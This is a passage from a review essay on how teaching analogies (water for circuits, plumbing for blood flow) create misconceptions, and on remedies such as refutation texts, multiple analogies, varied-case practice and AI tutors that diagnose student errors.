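| Single loop: current is the same all the way round (scale) | 0% | 0% | 40% |

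The prediction about resistors partly held. The mice group did better than the two water groups combined on both comparison questions, and the researchers found these differences significant. The differences on the scales were smaller and could easily be due to chance. The significant results need some caution, because the percentages for the comparison task fit two answers from each person, and the test appears to have treated the resulting 36 answers as independent. Treating them this way makes a difference look more certain than it is.

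The prediction about batteries failed. The reservoir group did no better than the pump group on parallel batteries, and the mice group, which was expected to struggle, did best. Its lead was significant on the scales. Much of the table could therefore fit a simpler explanation, that the mice group had a clearer lesson or better students.

The Gentners thought instead that many people misunderstood the picture they were given. They had also asked everyone about flow in the picture itself, such as how fast water would run from two reservoirs side by side. The reservoir group got 35% of these questions right, the pump group 42% and the mice group 32%. People who wrongly think that two reservoirs side by side produce more pressure than one will get the wrong answer about batteries, even if they map the picture onto the circuit correctly. The Gentners also thought that a one-page description was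 probably too little to persuade everyone to use a new picture.

These explanations for the failure are plausible, but the researchers gave them after seeing the results, and accepting them makes structure mapping harder to refute. They also don't explain why the mice group did so well on batteries. Direct replications of the two experiments are hard to find, so the evidence for the claim still comes largely from 15 people who chose their analogies and 18 who didn't.

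The reservoir analogy can work for someone who follows it through. *Learning physics in context* describes a class discussion of the Gentners' paper in which a student admitted they had always thought batteries behaved the opposite way. It reports that students who thought about the problem in terms of the paper's analogies reached the right answer.

### One battery and two bulbs

A small calculation shows how an analogy could support or block a particular error. Suppose that a 9-volt battery lights a bulb with a resistance of 90 ohms. By Ohm's law, the current is 9 / 90 = 0.1 amperes. Someone now connects a second identical bulb in parallel. Each bulb still has the full 9 volts across it, so each still carries 0.1 amperes and neither gets dimmer. The battery supplies 0.2 amperes, twice as much as before, and will run down sooner. (A real battery would sag slightly under the extra load, but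 the effect is usually small.)

Many learners believe that a battery supplies a fixed current, so they expect the original 0.1 amperes to split between the bulbs, giving each 0.05 amperes, and both bulbs to dim. They could find the mistake by applying Ohm's law again, since 0.05 amperes through 90 ohms needs only 4.5 volts and the battery provides 9.

The reservoir picture can prevent this error. If the height of the water sets the pressure, opening a second outlet at the same level leaves the flow through the first almost unchanged, and the reservoir empties faster. With the pump picture, a learner who imagines a constant pressure will get the right answer, but one who imagines a constant flow of ten litres a minute will divide those ten litres between two pipes. Experience at home may encourage the second idea, because the shower often weakens when someone turns on a tap. The mouse picture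 can also lead to either answer. If a large crowd of mice is waiting at the barrier, a second gate lets twice as many through, but a learner who imagines the loudspeaker sending out ten mice a second will send five to each gate.

The choice of analogy alone therefore doesn't determine which errors a learner makes. The errors also depend on whether the learner imagines the right kind of pump or crowd, and the teacher may never mention that the kinds differ.

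The Gentners' results provide less evidence about this error than they seem to. The highest score for the mice analogy, 93%, counted both "greater" and "the same" as correct for the current with parallel resistors. "The same" is correct for the current through each resistor, but for the current leaving the battery it is the answer that someone who believes the current is fixed would give. The scale task counted only "greater", and on that task the mice analogy's advantage was not significant.

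Other errors don't seem to come from any analogy a teacher would use. If the two bulbs are connected in series instead, the total resistance is 180 ohms, so 0.05 amperes flow through both and they are equally bright. A learner who thinks bulbs use up current expects the first to be brighter. Replacing the second bulb with one of 360 ohms reduces the current to 9 / 450 = 0.02 amperes everywhere, so the first bulb dims too. A learner who thinks effects only travel downstream expects the first bulb to stay as bright as before.

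Water in a closed loop of pipe gives the right answer to both questions. As much water leaves a narrow section as enters it, and narrowing the pipe at any point slows the flow all round the loop. Yet in the Gentners' second experiment, only a minority of the reservoir group said that the current was the same all the way round, and nobody outside that group did.

In later interviews, many people also misunderstood water, thinking that it flows strongly near the source, weakens along the pipe and drops sharply at a narrow section. The Gentners took this as evidence that people using an analogy carry over their wrong ideas about the familiar subject as faithfully as their correct ones. But people may have one general idea, that anything moving fades as it gets further from its source, and apply it separately to water and electricity. That would fit diSessa's account of small intuitive rules,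 while Chi would say that learners treat current as a substance that the bulb can consume. Researchers could separate these explanations by correcting people's ideas about water alone and seeing whether their answers about circuits improve.

### How students do on circuit tests now

Students still find simple circuits hard. The standard test is DIRECT, a set of 29 multiple-choice questions that Engelhardt and Beichner developed for high school and university students. In the accompanying interviews, students most often used the idea that a battery is a constant source of current.

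In *Transition Matrix Analysis*, Zu and Rebello (2026) gave DIRECT to 135 university students training to teach in elementary schools, before and after seven weeks of teaching on circuits. Each week included a lecture and a laboratory session of almost three hours. The students' average score rose from 7.0 to 9.6. Each question has five options, so guessing would give about 5.8.

The researchers also examined three questions about the power in a circuit, where certain wrong options match common misconceptions. The table shows how the answers changed when students worked alone.

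| Idea behind the answer | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 29% | 19% |
| The battery supplies a fixed current | 21% | 34% |
| Two batteries always make a bulb brighter | 32% | 37% |
| Other | 18% | 10% |

The reservoir picture should prevent the second wrong idea, since two batteries in parallel make a bulb no brighter than one. Discussion didn't help with these questions either. When the students retook the test in groups of three or four after the course, their average score on the whole test rose to 11.9, but the share of correct answers on these three questions fell to 13%.

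These students apparently learned more about circuits in general while becoming more likely to make two particular mistakes. The evidence is limited because it comes from only three questions, and Zu and Rebello had to assume which idea lay behind each option. The study had no second group learning from a different analogy, so it can't show whether any analogy caused the change. But fewer students gave answers that fit no common idea, which suggests that some moved from guessing to a consistent wrong belief during the course.

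### Blood vessels as household plumbing

People also often explain blood flow by comparing it to water. Rand Spiro's group traced several of their medical students' errors to this comparison, although it looks much safer than comparing electric current to water, because blood is itself a liquid in tubes.

Doctors call the total opposition to blood flow impedance. It has three parts:

- **Resistance** comes from friction and depends mainly on the width of the vessel. The pressure needed to overcome it equals the resistance times the flow.
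- **Compliance** is the stretchiness of the vessel, measured as the extra volume of blood it holds for each rise in pressure. It affects how much the pressure rises when the heart pushes in more blood.
- **Inertance** comes from the mass of the blood, which the heart has to speed up at every beat. The pressure needed equals the inertance times the rate at which the flow is changing.

Household pipes are stiff and the water in them usually flows steadily, so resistance is almost the only part that matters. (Inertance sometimes makes the pipes bang when someone shuts a tap quickly.) Arteries stretch and the heart beats, so all three parts matter in the body.

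According to Spiro and colleagues, students who reason from plumbing either leave out the last two parts or treat them as resistance. These students say stretchiness matters because a stretchy vessel can widen, which would let blood through more easily. They ignore the density of blood, which affects inertance, or confuse it with viscosity, which affects resistance. They make these errors even though their courses usually cover all three parts.

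The students know that blood vessels are not rigid. Structure mapping would predict this, since stiffness is an attribute of pipes and people mostly don't carry attributes over when they draw an analogy. The students do carry over the relation between pressure, width and flow, which is complete only when the pipe is stiff and the flow is steady. Telling them that arteries are soft would therefore only repeat what they already know.

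A simple model shows what they miss. It treats the arteries as one stretchy chamber that empties through a resistance, and leaves inertance out. The flow from the heart has a steady part, which is the average, and a pulsing part, which rises and falls around that average. Only the resistance opposes the steady part. For the pulsing part, the opposition is

|Z| = R / √(1 + (ωRC)²)

where R is the resistance, C is the compliance and ω is 2π times the number of beats per second.

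Realistic round figures for an adult are R = 1 mmHg·s/mL (1 mmHg of pressure for each millilitre per second of flow) and C = 1.5 mL/mmHg. At 75 beats a minute, the heart beats 1.25 times a second, so ω is about 7.85. Then ωRC is about 11.8, and |Z| is about 0.085. The opposition to the pulsing flow is less than a tenth of the opposition to the steady flow because the stretchy arteries take in blood during each beat and release it afterwards.

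Suppose the arteries stiffen and lose half their compliance but don't narrow. C falls to 0.75, ωRC falls to about 5.9, and |Z| rises to about 0.167, nearly double. If the pulsing flow swings 100 mL/s above and below its average, the pressure swings 17 mmHg in each direction instead of 8.5. The resistance is still 1, so the average pressure for a given average flow doesn't change.

A student who treats compliance as resistance can't explain this. She would ask whether the arteries had narrowed, learn that they had not, and conclude that the heart's task was unchanged, even though the heart now has to pump against a higher peak pressure at every beat.

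The equation also describes an electric circuit with a resistor and a capacitor, which stores charge much as an artery stores blood. Electricity would therefore be a better analogy for blood flow than plumbing, although teachers explain electricity itself by comparing it to plumbing. Students might avoid the error if the analogy included something that stretches and something that beats. Spiro's group recommended adding further analogies for much the same reason.

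### Eight ways an analogy can mislead

Spiro and colleagues examined several analogies, including plumbing. They sorted the resulting errors into eight kinds and matched each with an example from medicine.

| How the analogy misleads | Example |
|---|---|
| A feature of the source has side effects that don't apply to the target | Stiff pipes make width the main obstacle to flow, so students explain the effects of stretchiness by width too. |
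| Something important in the target has no counterpart in the source | Tap water has steady pressure, so students leave out the effort of speeding up the blood at each beat. |
| Learners add something to the target that only the source has | A single leg-muscle fibre weakens when it is very long, so students add the same decline to the curve for the whole heart. |
| Learners give the target the source's value for a shared feature | Skeletal muscle works at full activation, so students don't consider that activation in the heart can vary. |
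| The source describes how the target looks but not what causes it | A failing heart looks like a saggy balloon, so students assume that stretching weakened it. |
| The source shows the target at the wrong scale | Soap bubbles illustrate the air sacs of the lung, but the important process happens inside the bubble's thin wall. |
| A technical term has an everyday meaning | "Compliance" suggests that a vessel gives way or obeys orders. |
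| Loose descriptive words suggest the wrong picture | Teachers call the flow between heartbeats "run-off", so students think that the arteries are passive. |

When a tube connects a small soap bubble to a large one, the small one empties into the large one. The air sacs of the lung don't do this, because the lung produces surfactant, a substance that lowers the surface tension of the fluid lining them. A student who pictures only two bubbles joined by a tube doesn't consider the fluid in their walls, so she can't see why the lung behaves differently.

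"Run-off" misleads in another way. The arteries stretch and store blood under pressure during each beat, then spring back between beats and push the blood onward. Students who have heard that blood merely drains away tend to miss this. Similarly, saying that blood "pools" in the veins encourages students to imagine a reservoir separate from the circulation. The group admitted that examples based on words are closer to metaphor than to analogy, but thought they mislead people in the same way.

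A single analogy can mislead in several ways. Comparing a muscle fibre to a rowing crew wrongly suggests that the arms in the fibre can tangle like oars and that they all pull at the same time. It also leaves out everything to do with the fibre's width.

The list is useful for a teacher who wants to check an analogy before using it, but it is weak evidence that analogies cause errors. The group took the examples from interviews about other topics, in which analogies happened to come up, and its paper on analogies doesn't say how many students each example came from. The group also didn't compare these students with others who had learned about blood flow without drawing on plumbing, who would be hard to find because everyone is familiar with taps.

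In at least one case, the belief may have come before the analogy. Spiro and colleagues think students compared the whole heart to a single muscle fibre largely on their own, partly because the students assumed that a whole behaves like its parts. A student who assumed this would probably have made the same mistake even if she had never seen the fibre's graph.

### Experiments in which analogies helped

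Spiro and colleagues wrote that there was ample evidence that analogies help beginners. More recent studies support this claim, some more strongly than others.

German research published in 1983 and 1995 found that comparing a circuit to closed water pipes can reinforce common misconceptions. One likely reason is that students have little experience of pressure in closed pipes, where water looks and feels the same at high and low pressure. They do know air pressure from footballs and bicycle tyres. Burde and Wilhelm therefore designed a course, described in *Teaching electric circuits with a focus on potential differences* (2020), that starts with air flowing from high pressure to low. It then presents voltage as an "electric pressure difference" that drives current in the same way. To introduce resistance, the course first teaches students that a folded scarf impedes their breath, and then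 that a resistor impedes a current.

The researchers compared this course with ordinary teaching in a study of 790 middle school students in Frankfurt. Nineteen classes took the new course and 17 learned the usual way, for about the same number of lessons. To get a point on the final test, a student needed both the right answer and the right reason. The new course raised scores by about 3.9 points out of 26, which is 0.94 standard deviations and a large effect for a school course. Its students were less likely than the others to hold some common misconceptions and about equally likely to hold the rest.

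Compared with the Gentners' experiments, this is much stronger evidence that teaching with a well-chosen analogy can reduce errors. But it doesn't show how much the analogy itself helped, because the new course also introduced voltage before current, used colours to show electric pressure and spent less time on formulas. White and Frederiksen had also put voltage at the centre of their graded models, without relying on an analogy with air. The researchers also didn't assign students to the two courses at random, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

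A height analogy may work for a similar reason. *3D-Printable Height Models for DC Circuits* (2018) describes plastic models in which height stands for voltage, to help students distinguish voltage from the current it causes. In these models, two bulbs in parallel are two slopes that start and finish at the same levels. Students who believe that current is fixed can see that adding the second slope doesn't make the first less steep. The developers report promising results, especially for voltage, but planned a longer study to measure what students learn.

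Water analogies have sometimes worked well. *Improving Student Understanding of Electric Circuits Through Real-World Analogies* reports that, in a preliminary study of 50 engineering students, those who learned with analogies scored 12% higher on quizzes. Water analogies were the most effective, while a running-track analogy had mixed success. Engineering students may understand water pressure better than schoolchildren do, which would fit the Gentners' view that an analogy helps only people who understand what it draws on.

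How students use an analogy can matter as well as which one they get. *Seeking instructional specificity* (2015) compared two ways of teaching electric potential with the same analogy, contour maps, on which lines join places of equal height. Some students used the maps to work out a general rule about electricity, while others applied the comparison to one example at a time. Those who looked for a general rule were better at finding and using the correct relation between electric field and electric potential.

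The Frankfurt test came at the end of the unit, so it can't rule out errors that appear years later. Air differs from electric charge in ways that the lessons didn't need to mention. Air in a pumped-up tyre is much denser than the air outside, while the electrons in a wire are almost equally dense on both sides of a bulb. A student who remembers the tyre too literally could still light every bulb correctly, and learn only in a later physics course that she had pictured the wire wrongly.

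## Whether later teaching can undo an early model

A student who discovers in a later course that she has misunderstood something still has to change how she thinks about it. Feltovich and colleagues describe three ways this can fail: she may keep the wrong idea, learn the right one and then forget it, or remember it but not think of it when a new case requires it. They call this last kind of knowledge "inert", an idea they take from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead.

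A test at the end of a lesson shows only whether a student can give the right answer that day. To find out whether a remedy has worked, researchers also need to test the student much later, and on new cases.

### Warnings about an analogy's limits

The easiest remedy is to tell students where an analogy breaks down. Gray and Holyoak, in *Teaching by Analogy*, think an imperfect analogy can still be useful if the teacher recognises its faults. For example, a teacher can compare a cell to a kitchen even though a kitchen doesn't reproduce by splitting in two. Spiro and colleagues are more pessimistic. They report that students who hear an analogy with warnings tend, over time, to remember its core and forget the warnings. They doubt that even very detailed warnings are enough.

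The group gave no data for this claim. It did not count how many students had heard a warning, or how many of those still remembered it when they made the mistake. Its example of household plumbing shows that students can make mistakes after a full lesson on blood flow, but not that anyone had warned them about pipes. The group recommended explicit warnings as part of its remedy, so it presumably thought they did some good.

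Controlled tests of warnings about teaching analogies are hard to find, but psychologists have run similar experiments with false claims. In 2005, Ian Skurnik and colleagues showed people health claims and told them which were false. Three days later, older adults who had heard three times that a claim was false were more likely to remember it as true than those who had heard it once. They remembered the claim but forgot that it was false, much as Spiro's group describes. Younger adults did not show this effect. In 2010, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues warned people that readers often keep relying on information after it is corrected. People who received the warning relied less on a retracted detail in a news story, but they still relied on it to some extent. The warning worked better when they also received another explanation of the events.

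Warnings therefore probably help a little, and more when the student has another idea to replace the faulty one. A student who knows only that blood vessels differ from pipes still has no other model to reason with.

### Explaining away the evidence

Students who remember the correct facts can still find reasons to discount them. Feltovich, Coulson and Spiro studied this in medical students, in a 1994 report on the stability of concepts and a 2001 chapter in the book *Smart Machines in Education*. They used the term "knowledge shields" for the arguments learners use to explain away evidence against a belief, and listed about two dozen kinds. For example, a student who thinks that hearts fail from overstretching might accept that weak activation plays a part but call it a minor one, or accept it for a single fibre in a laboratory but deny that it matters in a living patient.

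In 1993, Clark Chinn and William Brewer published a broader list of seven responses to evidence that contradicts a theory, based on the history of science and research with students. The table applies them to an imaginary student who believes that overstretched muscle fibres cause heart failure, and who then learns that the fibres of a failing heart are not abnormally long.

| Response | What the student might think |
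|---|---|
| Ignoring the evidence | Nothing, because she doesn't stop to consider it |
| Rejecting it | The researchers must have measured the fibres badly |
| Excluding it | That result concerns a different kind of heart failure |
| Setting it aside for now | Somebody will explain this later |
| Reinterpreting it | The fibres overstretched earlier and have since recovered |
| Changing a detail of the theory | Stretching weakens the heart by damaging the fibres, even if they don't stay long |
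| Changing the theory | The heart weakened for another reason and enlarged afterwards |

Students give up the belief only in the last response. The two lists overlap, since many knowledge shields are ways of rejecting, excluding or reinterpreting evidence. But a student who ignores the evidence or sets it aside needs no argument, so a teacher who answers every argument may still not change the student's mind. Chinn and Brewer also point out that scientists respond in the same ways, sometimes with good reason, because a surprising result is often a mistake.

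Neither list shows that these responses cause misconceptions to last. A student who defends her belief when an interviewer contradicts it may be looking for something to say, and might drop the belief a week later. Rich, Van Loon and colleagues offer more direct evidence that believing a correction matters. In two experiments, they corrected people's misconceptions, sometimes with an explanation, and asked participants how much they believed each correction. A week later, participants had changed their answers more often where they had believed the correction. But the researchers did not control which corrections participants believed, and corrections may have been easier to believe when participants had never held the original idea firmly.

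### Refutation texts

A textbook usually gives the correct account without mentioning the mistakes readers are likely to make. The medical students' main textbook explained heart failure this way, and many of its readers still blamed overstretching. In a refutation text, the author states the misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct account. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives the example of the peregrine falcon. Many people believe it is on the United States list of endangered and threatened species, but the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

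The psychologist Panayiota Kendeou and her colleagues explain why this should help in their influential Knowledge Revision Components framework. They assume that people never erase an idea from long-term memory, and that reading about a subject automatically brings related ideas to mind. When an author states the misconception next to the correction, the reader has both in mind and can notice the conflict. The author's explanation then connects the correct idea to other things the reader knows, which makes it easier to recall. The next time the subject comes up, the two ideas compete, and the reader answers correctly if the new one is stronger. The framework fits the evidence that people suppress old ideas without losing them.

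Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons from 33 studies, with 3,869 participants. In each comparison, one group read a refutation text and another learned the same general information without one. The refutation groups scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.51), which means the average reader of a refutation text would score higher than about 66% of the other group. The benefit was about as large when the two texts were similar in length, so it doesn't seem to come just from reading more.

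The true benefit may be smaller, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal. The average effect was 0.45 in journal articles but only 0.11 in dissertations. When Schroeder and Kucera adjusted for studies that might be missing, the overall effect fell to 0.28. They reasonably considered this a modest change that did not alter their conclusion. At the adjusted effect, though, the average reader would have scored higher than 61% of the other group, rather than 66%.

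In *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) searched more widely and registered their methods in advance. They found 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, with 10,265 participants. Refutation texts increased correct beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations and reduced incorrect ones by 0.38. This larger analysis makes it unlikely that the benefit appears only because failed studies went unpublished.

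The effect varies a lot between studies, though. Danielson and colleagues estimate that the effect on correct beliefs in a new study could be anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26. They tested 26 features of the texts, readers and experiments, and none explained the differences. Refutation texts helped about as much whether or not studies screened out people who already had highly accurate beliefs. That is a little surprising if the method works by making readers confront their own mistakes, since readers who have made no mistake should gain less.

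Some researchers used to worry that repeating a misconception would strengthen it by making it more familiar. The experiment with older adults supported this worry, but Danielson and colleagues say later evidence shows that such effects are rare and small. So a teacher can mention the error without much fear of spreading it.

### How long the correction lasts

Schroeder and Kucera used the latest test from each study and grouped the results by the time between the reading and the test. One study did not report this delay.

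| Time between reading and test | Number of comparisons | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 17 | 0.39 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 11 | 0.38 |
| 8 days to 1 month | 13 | 0.43 |
| More than 1 month | 2 | 0.56 |

The benefit shows no sign of fading in the first month. After the first month, the evidence comes from only 164 people, and the confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 1.07. The rows also compare different studies, with different texts and readers, instead of following the same people over time.

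Danielson and colleagues likewise found that the delay made no significant difference, but results differ among the individual studies they cite. In one, a refutation text corrected myths that teachers, therapists and other professionals believed about autism, but the effect later faded. In another, students still had an advantage six months after the teaching.

Research on fact-checking is less encouraging. In two experiments with 6,983 participants, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* found that fact-checks changed people's beliefs immediately, but that the effects largely disappeared within two weeks. Simple reminders made the effects last significantly longer. A fact-check usually corrects one claim, while a lesson can explain a whole subject, so the effects of teaching may last longer. Reminders also take little effort, so a teacher has no reason to rely on a single correction.

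Another experiment tested whether the order of error and correction matters. According to Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation*, 152 college students read a false article about the dangers of adding fluoride to drinking water. Some also read an article that simply gave the facts, and others read one that first refuted the false claims. Lab Manager reports that the students learned something in every version of the experiment. Those who read the false article and then the plain facts did worst, while the refutation helped whether it came before or after the false article. The worst order resembles what happens when a student starts with a wrong model and then reads an ordinary textbook. However, the students in the experiment had only just read the false article and had not spent years reasoning from it.

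### Whether readers use the correction elsewhere

People who can answer a question correctly after a misconception has been corrected may still not use the corrected idea in a new setting. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* (2021) tested this in three experiments. Participants read refutation texts and then other texts designed to bring the old misconceptions back to mind. In the first two experiments, the second text came soon after the first, and the misconceptions interfered less with people's reading. In the third, the researchers increased the gap, and participants no longer transferred what they had learned, even though their questionnaire answers suggested that they had revised their beliefs before the transfer task.

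This is the most direct evidence that refutation can correct answers without improving later judgement. It concerns one kind of transfer, reading another text, and the two meta-analyses don't settle whether the result is typical. Schroeder and Kucera, for example, grouped tests by format, such as multiple-choice or open-ended, and not by whether they included new cases.

A single text also works best when it corrects a single belief. Danielson and colleagues note that most researchers expect more deeply rooted ideas to need longer and more interactive teaching. Someone who learns that a vaccine doesn't cause infertility may treat this as an isolated fact and understand no more about viruses than before. If Spiro's group was right that several beliefs support the heart-failure error, it would be hard to correct with one text, because the author would have to refute each belief and explain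 how they fit together.

### Adding more analogies

Spiro and colleagues thought the best way to counter a vivid but misleading analogy was with another vivid analogy. A teacher keeps the first analogy for what it gets right, adds a second to correct a particular error, and keeps adding more until together they cover everything important.

They worked this out for the muscle fibre, which students often compare to a rowing crew. Two of the additions are a turnbuckle and finger cuffs. A turnbuckle is a metal frame with a threaded rod in each end, and turning the frame draws both rods inward. Finger cuffs are a woven toy tube that tightens around a child's fingers as she tries to pull them out.

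| Analogy | What it shows correctly | What is still missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rowing crew | Many small arms pull, return and pull again | The arms seem to move in unison and might tangle, and the whole boat moves one way |
| Two crews facing each other in one boat | The arms pull toward the middle | Oars slip through water, but the arms in a muscle grip something |
| Turnbuckle | Attached parts move inward without changing length, and can go only so far | It has no arms, and says little about how far the fibre can stretch |
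| Finger cuffs | The fibre gets thinner as it stretches, and reaches a limit | Nothing inside the tube pulls |
| Galley whose rowers pull when someone calls their numbers | Only some of the arms pull at any moment | It leaves out how the rowers get their energy |

The first analogy implied that all the arms pull together, and the galley corrects this. The finger cuffs matter for heart failure because they show why a fibre can't go on stretching. The group found no easy analogy for the chemistry that supplies the energy, though it suggested using the fact that rowers also have to eat. For the failing heart as a whole, it proposed replacing the saggy balloon with a dying car battery, which loses power without being stretched.

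Students would have trouble keeping all these pictures in mind, so the group suggested laying them over one another, on a computer screen or in the imagination, and making some brighter depending on the question. For a question about a very long fibre, the finger cuffs would stand out, with the two crews drawn on top so that students could use both pictures at once. For a question about a very short fibre, the turnbuckle would replace the cuffs.

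The method has a weakness that the group did not discuss. Students have to remember which picture suits which question, and this is much the same knowledge as the warnings they supposedly forget. The pictures also leave part of the original error uncorrected. The group says a short fibre is weak because shortening reduces its activation, but the turnbuckle suggests a purely mechanical limit, and no other picture connects activation with length.

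Spiro and colleagues had not completed any formal experiments on the overlaid pictures. They reported that the method worked well in informal use and invited readers to consider how much they had learned from following the example. But readers of a research paper on analogies are not typical students, and they can't easily tell whether they would have learned as much from a good diagram.

Mei-Hung Chiu and Jing-Wen Lin tested the general idea in a small controlled trial, reported in *Promoting fourth graders' conceptual change of their understanding of electric current* (2005). They randomly assigned 32 children to learn about series and parallel circuits with no analogy, one analogy, several similar analogies or several complementary ones. They concluded that analogies deepened the children's understanding and helped them overcome misconceptions. They also traced the children's difficulties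 to assumptions about what kind of thing electricity is, which agrees with Chi's account.

Four equal groups would have had eight children each. With groups that small, the difference between any two averages is uncertain by about one standard deviation in either direction. If complementary analogies were truly better than a single one by half a standard deviation, a valuable improvement, the trial would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting it. Its results are compatible with a large advantage for several analogies, no advantage, or some harm.

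Analogies may harm some students. Gray and Holyoak say that analogies usually improve learning but help most when students already know the source well. They cite research in which less able students did worse with analogies than without them. With each added analogy, students must know another source and hold another comparison in mind, so a set of five might widen the gap between stronger and weaker students.

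### Practice on varied cases

People often fail to use what they know because they don't notice that it applies. Gray and Holyoak describe a well-known demonstration in which Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a tumour without destroying the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of students thought of this unaided. Among students who had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, about 40% found the answer without a hint, and roughly another 30% found it only after being told that the story might help.

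Comparing several examples makes such connections easier, because people begin to see what the examples have in common. According to cognitive flexibility theory, cases in an ill-structured domain share too little for one general rule to cover them, so students also need to learn how the same idea changes from case to case. In the method Spiro's group called criss-crossing, a teacher divides each case into short scenes, and students return to the same scene several times, each time alongside different scenes and to consider a different idea.

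The group's best-known example was a computer program about the film *Citizen Kane*. Students chose one or more of ten themes, such as the corrupting effect of wealth, and the program replayed the scenes that illustrated their choice. Each theme could pass for a full explanation of Kane's character. Students were supposed to learn not to settle for one by seeing the same scenes used to illustrate several.

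Spiro and colleagues describe a trial of the method in their report to the Army, and Michael Jacobson and Spiro published it in full in 1995. Thirty-four learners studied how technology affects society using a hypertext, a computer text with links between its parts. It contained six cases, including a French attempt to develop an electric car and experiments with artificial hearts. Expert commentaries connected the cases to six themes, such as freedom and control. After everyone had read this material, the researchers randomly assigned the learners either to criss-cross the cases through 15 combinations of themes or to practise with multiple-choice questions.

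The learners attended four two-hour sessions, which included about four hours of teaching in total. At the end of the second and fourth sessions, they took a test of facts and wrote essays about new situations.

| Average score | Criss-crossing | Multiple-choice practice |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, both tests | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Essay after session 2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Essay after session 4 | 9.5 | 7.2 |

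The practice group remembered more facts, while the criss-crossing group eventually wrote better essays about the new situations. The difference in the first essay was not significant, but the researchers had expected the benefit to take time because students need a while to absorb several perspectives. The result also supports their complaint that memory tests can favour the wrong kind of teaching.

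The trial is still a narrow test of the theory. Both groups began with the same varied cases and themes and differed only in how they continued, so the trial doesn't show that variety is better than a single case or a single theme. Multiple-choice practice is also a weak comparison when the final task is an essay. An ordinary seminar in which students discussed new cases might have done as well as criss-crossing. More importantly, the learners did not start with a known misconception, so the trial suggests that criss-crossing helps people apply new knowledge but doesn't show that it can undo an old model.

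Spiro's group described its two earlier studies, which did not use computers, as only preliminary evidence. In a 1998 review of educational hypermedia, or linked computer material, Andrew Dillon and Ralph Gabbard found that its benefits were largely limited to tasks that involved searching quickly through a lot of information and comparing it. But the hypermedia they reviewed often lacked the features that Spiro's group considered essential, so their findings give more reason for caution about the technology than about teaching with varied cases.

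### AI tutors that look for the misconception

Whoever writes a refutation text has to guess which mistake the reader will make. A tutor can find out by asking the student, and an AI tutor could in principle do this for every student.

Jin, Dass and Goel (2026), in *From Explanation to Diagnosis*, added this ability to Ivy, an AI coach for a graduate course at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The original version could explain the correct procedure but had no information about why students went wrong. The researchers used the instructor's notes on nine quiz questions with 22 wrong answers to record the belief that probably led to each wrong answer and the kind of help that would suit it. When a student picks a wrong answer, Ivy uses that record to write its feedback.

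Raters then compared feedback from the two versions, scoring each quality from 0 to 2.

| Quality of the feedback | Without diagnosis | With diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| Does it address this student's mistake? | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Does it tell the student what to try next? | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| Would it help the student see when the skill applies elsewhere? | 0.55 | 1.32 |
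| Does the kind of help suit the kind of mistake? | 0.71 | 1.42 |

All the differences except the first were significant. The scores show that an AI system can give accurate explanations that do little to address a student's error, and that information about likely misconceptions improves those explanations. But no students took part in the evaluation, so the fourth row records only the raters' opinions of what would help with transfer. The system also treats each wrong answer as having one main cause, when it may have several, as with the physics students who could explain an answer they didn't believe.

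Trials with learners are beginning to appear. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by El Fathi and colleagues, in which first-year engineering students understood thermodynamics better and had fewer misconceptions after inquiry-based lessons that included generative AI. In another 2025 study, Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard found that physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor at home than from an active learning class on the same material. Kestin's team tested students right after the lessons and measured general learning rather than the correction of entrenched errors.

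The best evidence that a conversation with an AI system can produce lasting corrections comes from outside education. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI system then argued against those reasons in a short conversation. Confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The effect lasted longer than that of the fact-checks, perhaps because the system could answer each person's own objections. If so, such a tutor might deal with knowledge shields better than any fixed text. But most participants did not abandon their theory, and a belief about a conspiracy differs from a model that someone uses to solve problems.

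### Corrected answers and better judgement

Refutation has by far the best support as a way of correcting answers, and its effects seem to last at least some weeks. There is much weaker evidence that it changes what people do with new material, because the benefit disappeared in the one direct test with a longer delay. Criss-crossing improved essays on unfamiliar situations in a single small trial, but nobody in that trial had an old model to overcome. No test of warnings or sets of analogies has been large enough to show whether they correct answers or help people with new material. Trials of AI tutors have mostly measured learning soon after the lesson.

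The two better-supported methods could complement each other. If an old model survives and competes with the correct one, as Kendeou's framework assumes, the student has to use the correct one over the old one in every new case, and a single refutation gives practice with only one case. A teacher could instead refute the same error in several different cases, spread over months. A medical student would then learn why overstretching fails to explain one patient's weak heart, and later have to recognise the same mistake in a patient whose illness looked different. None of the studies here tested that combination on people with an entrenched misconception.

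## People who supervise machines with a simplified model: pilots and users of AI

People who supervise automated systems also learn a simplified model of them, from training courses, manuals or the systems' own displays. They must decide when to trust the system and when to step in, often with little time to think. If the classroom research applies to them, they are likely to handle ordinary situations well and make mistakes in the situations their model leaves out.

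### Designers simplify too

Paul Feltovich, who had studied the medical students with Spiro, later applied reductive bias to engineering. In *Keeping it too simple*, Feltovich, Hoffman and colleagues (2004) argue that people who design technology for complex work face the same difficulties as the people who do that work, and therefore oversimplify too. The team expected designers to defend their simplifications with knowledge shields, as the medical students had.

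Hoffman (2005), writing with David Woods of Ohio State University, describes the typical mistake of assuming that a design idea will have the same effect in every workplace. Someone who can't keep up with her email might want dictation software. But her colleagues would get the software too and send more messages, so she would soon be as overloaded as before. A designer who counts only the minutes saved on each message assumes that everything else will stay the same.

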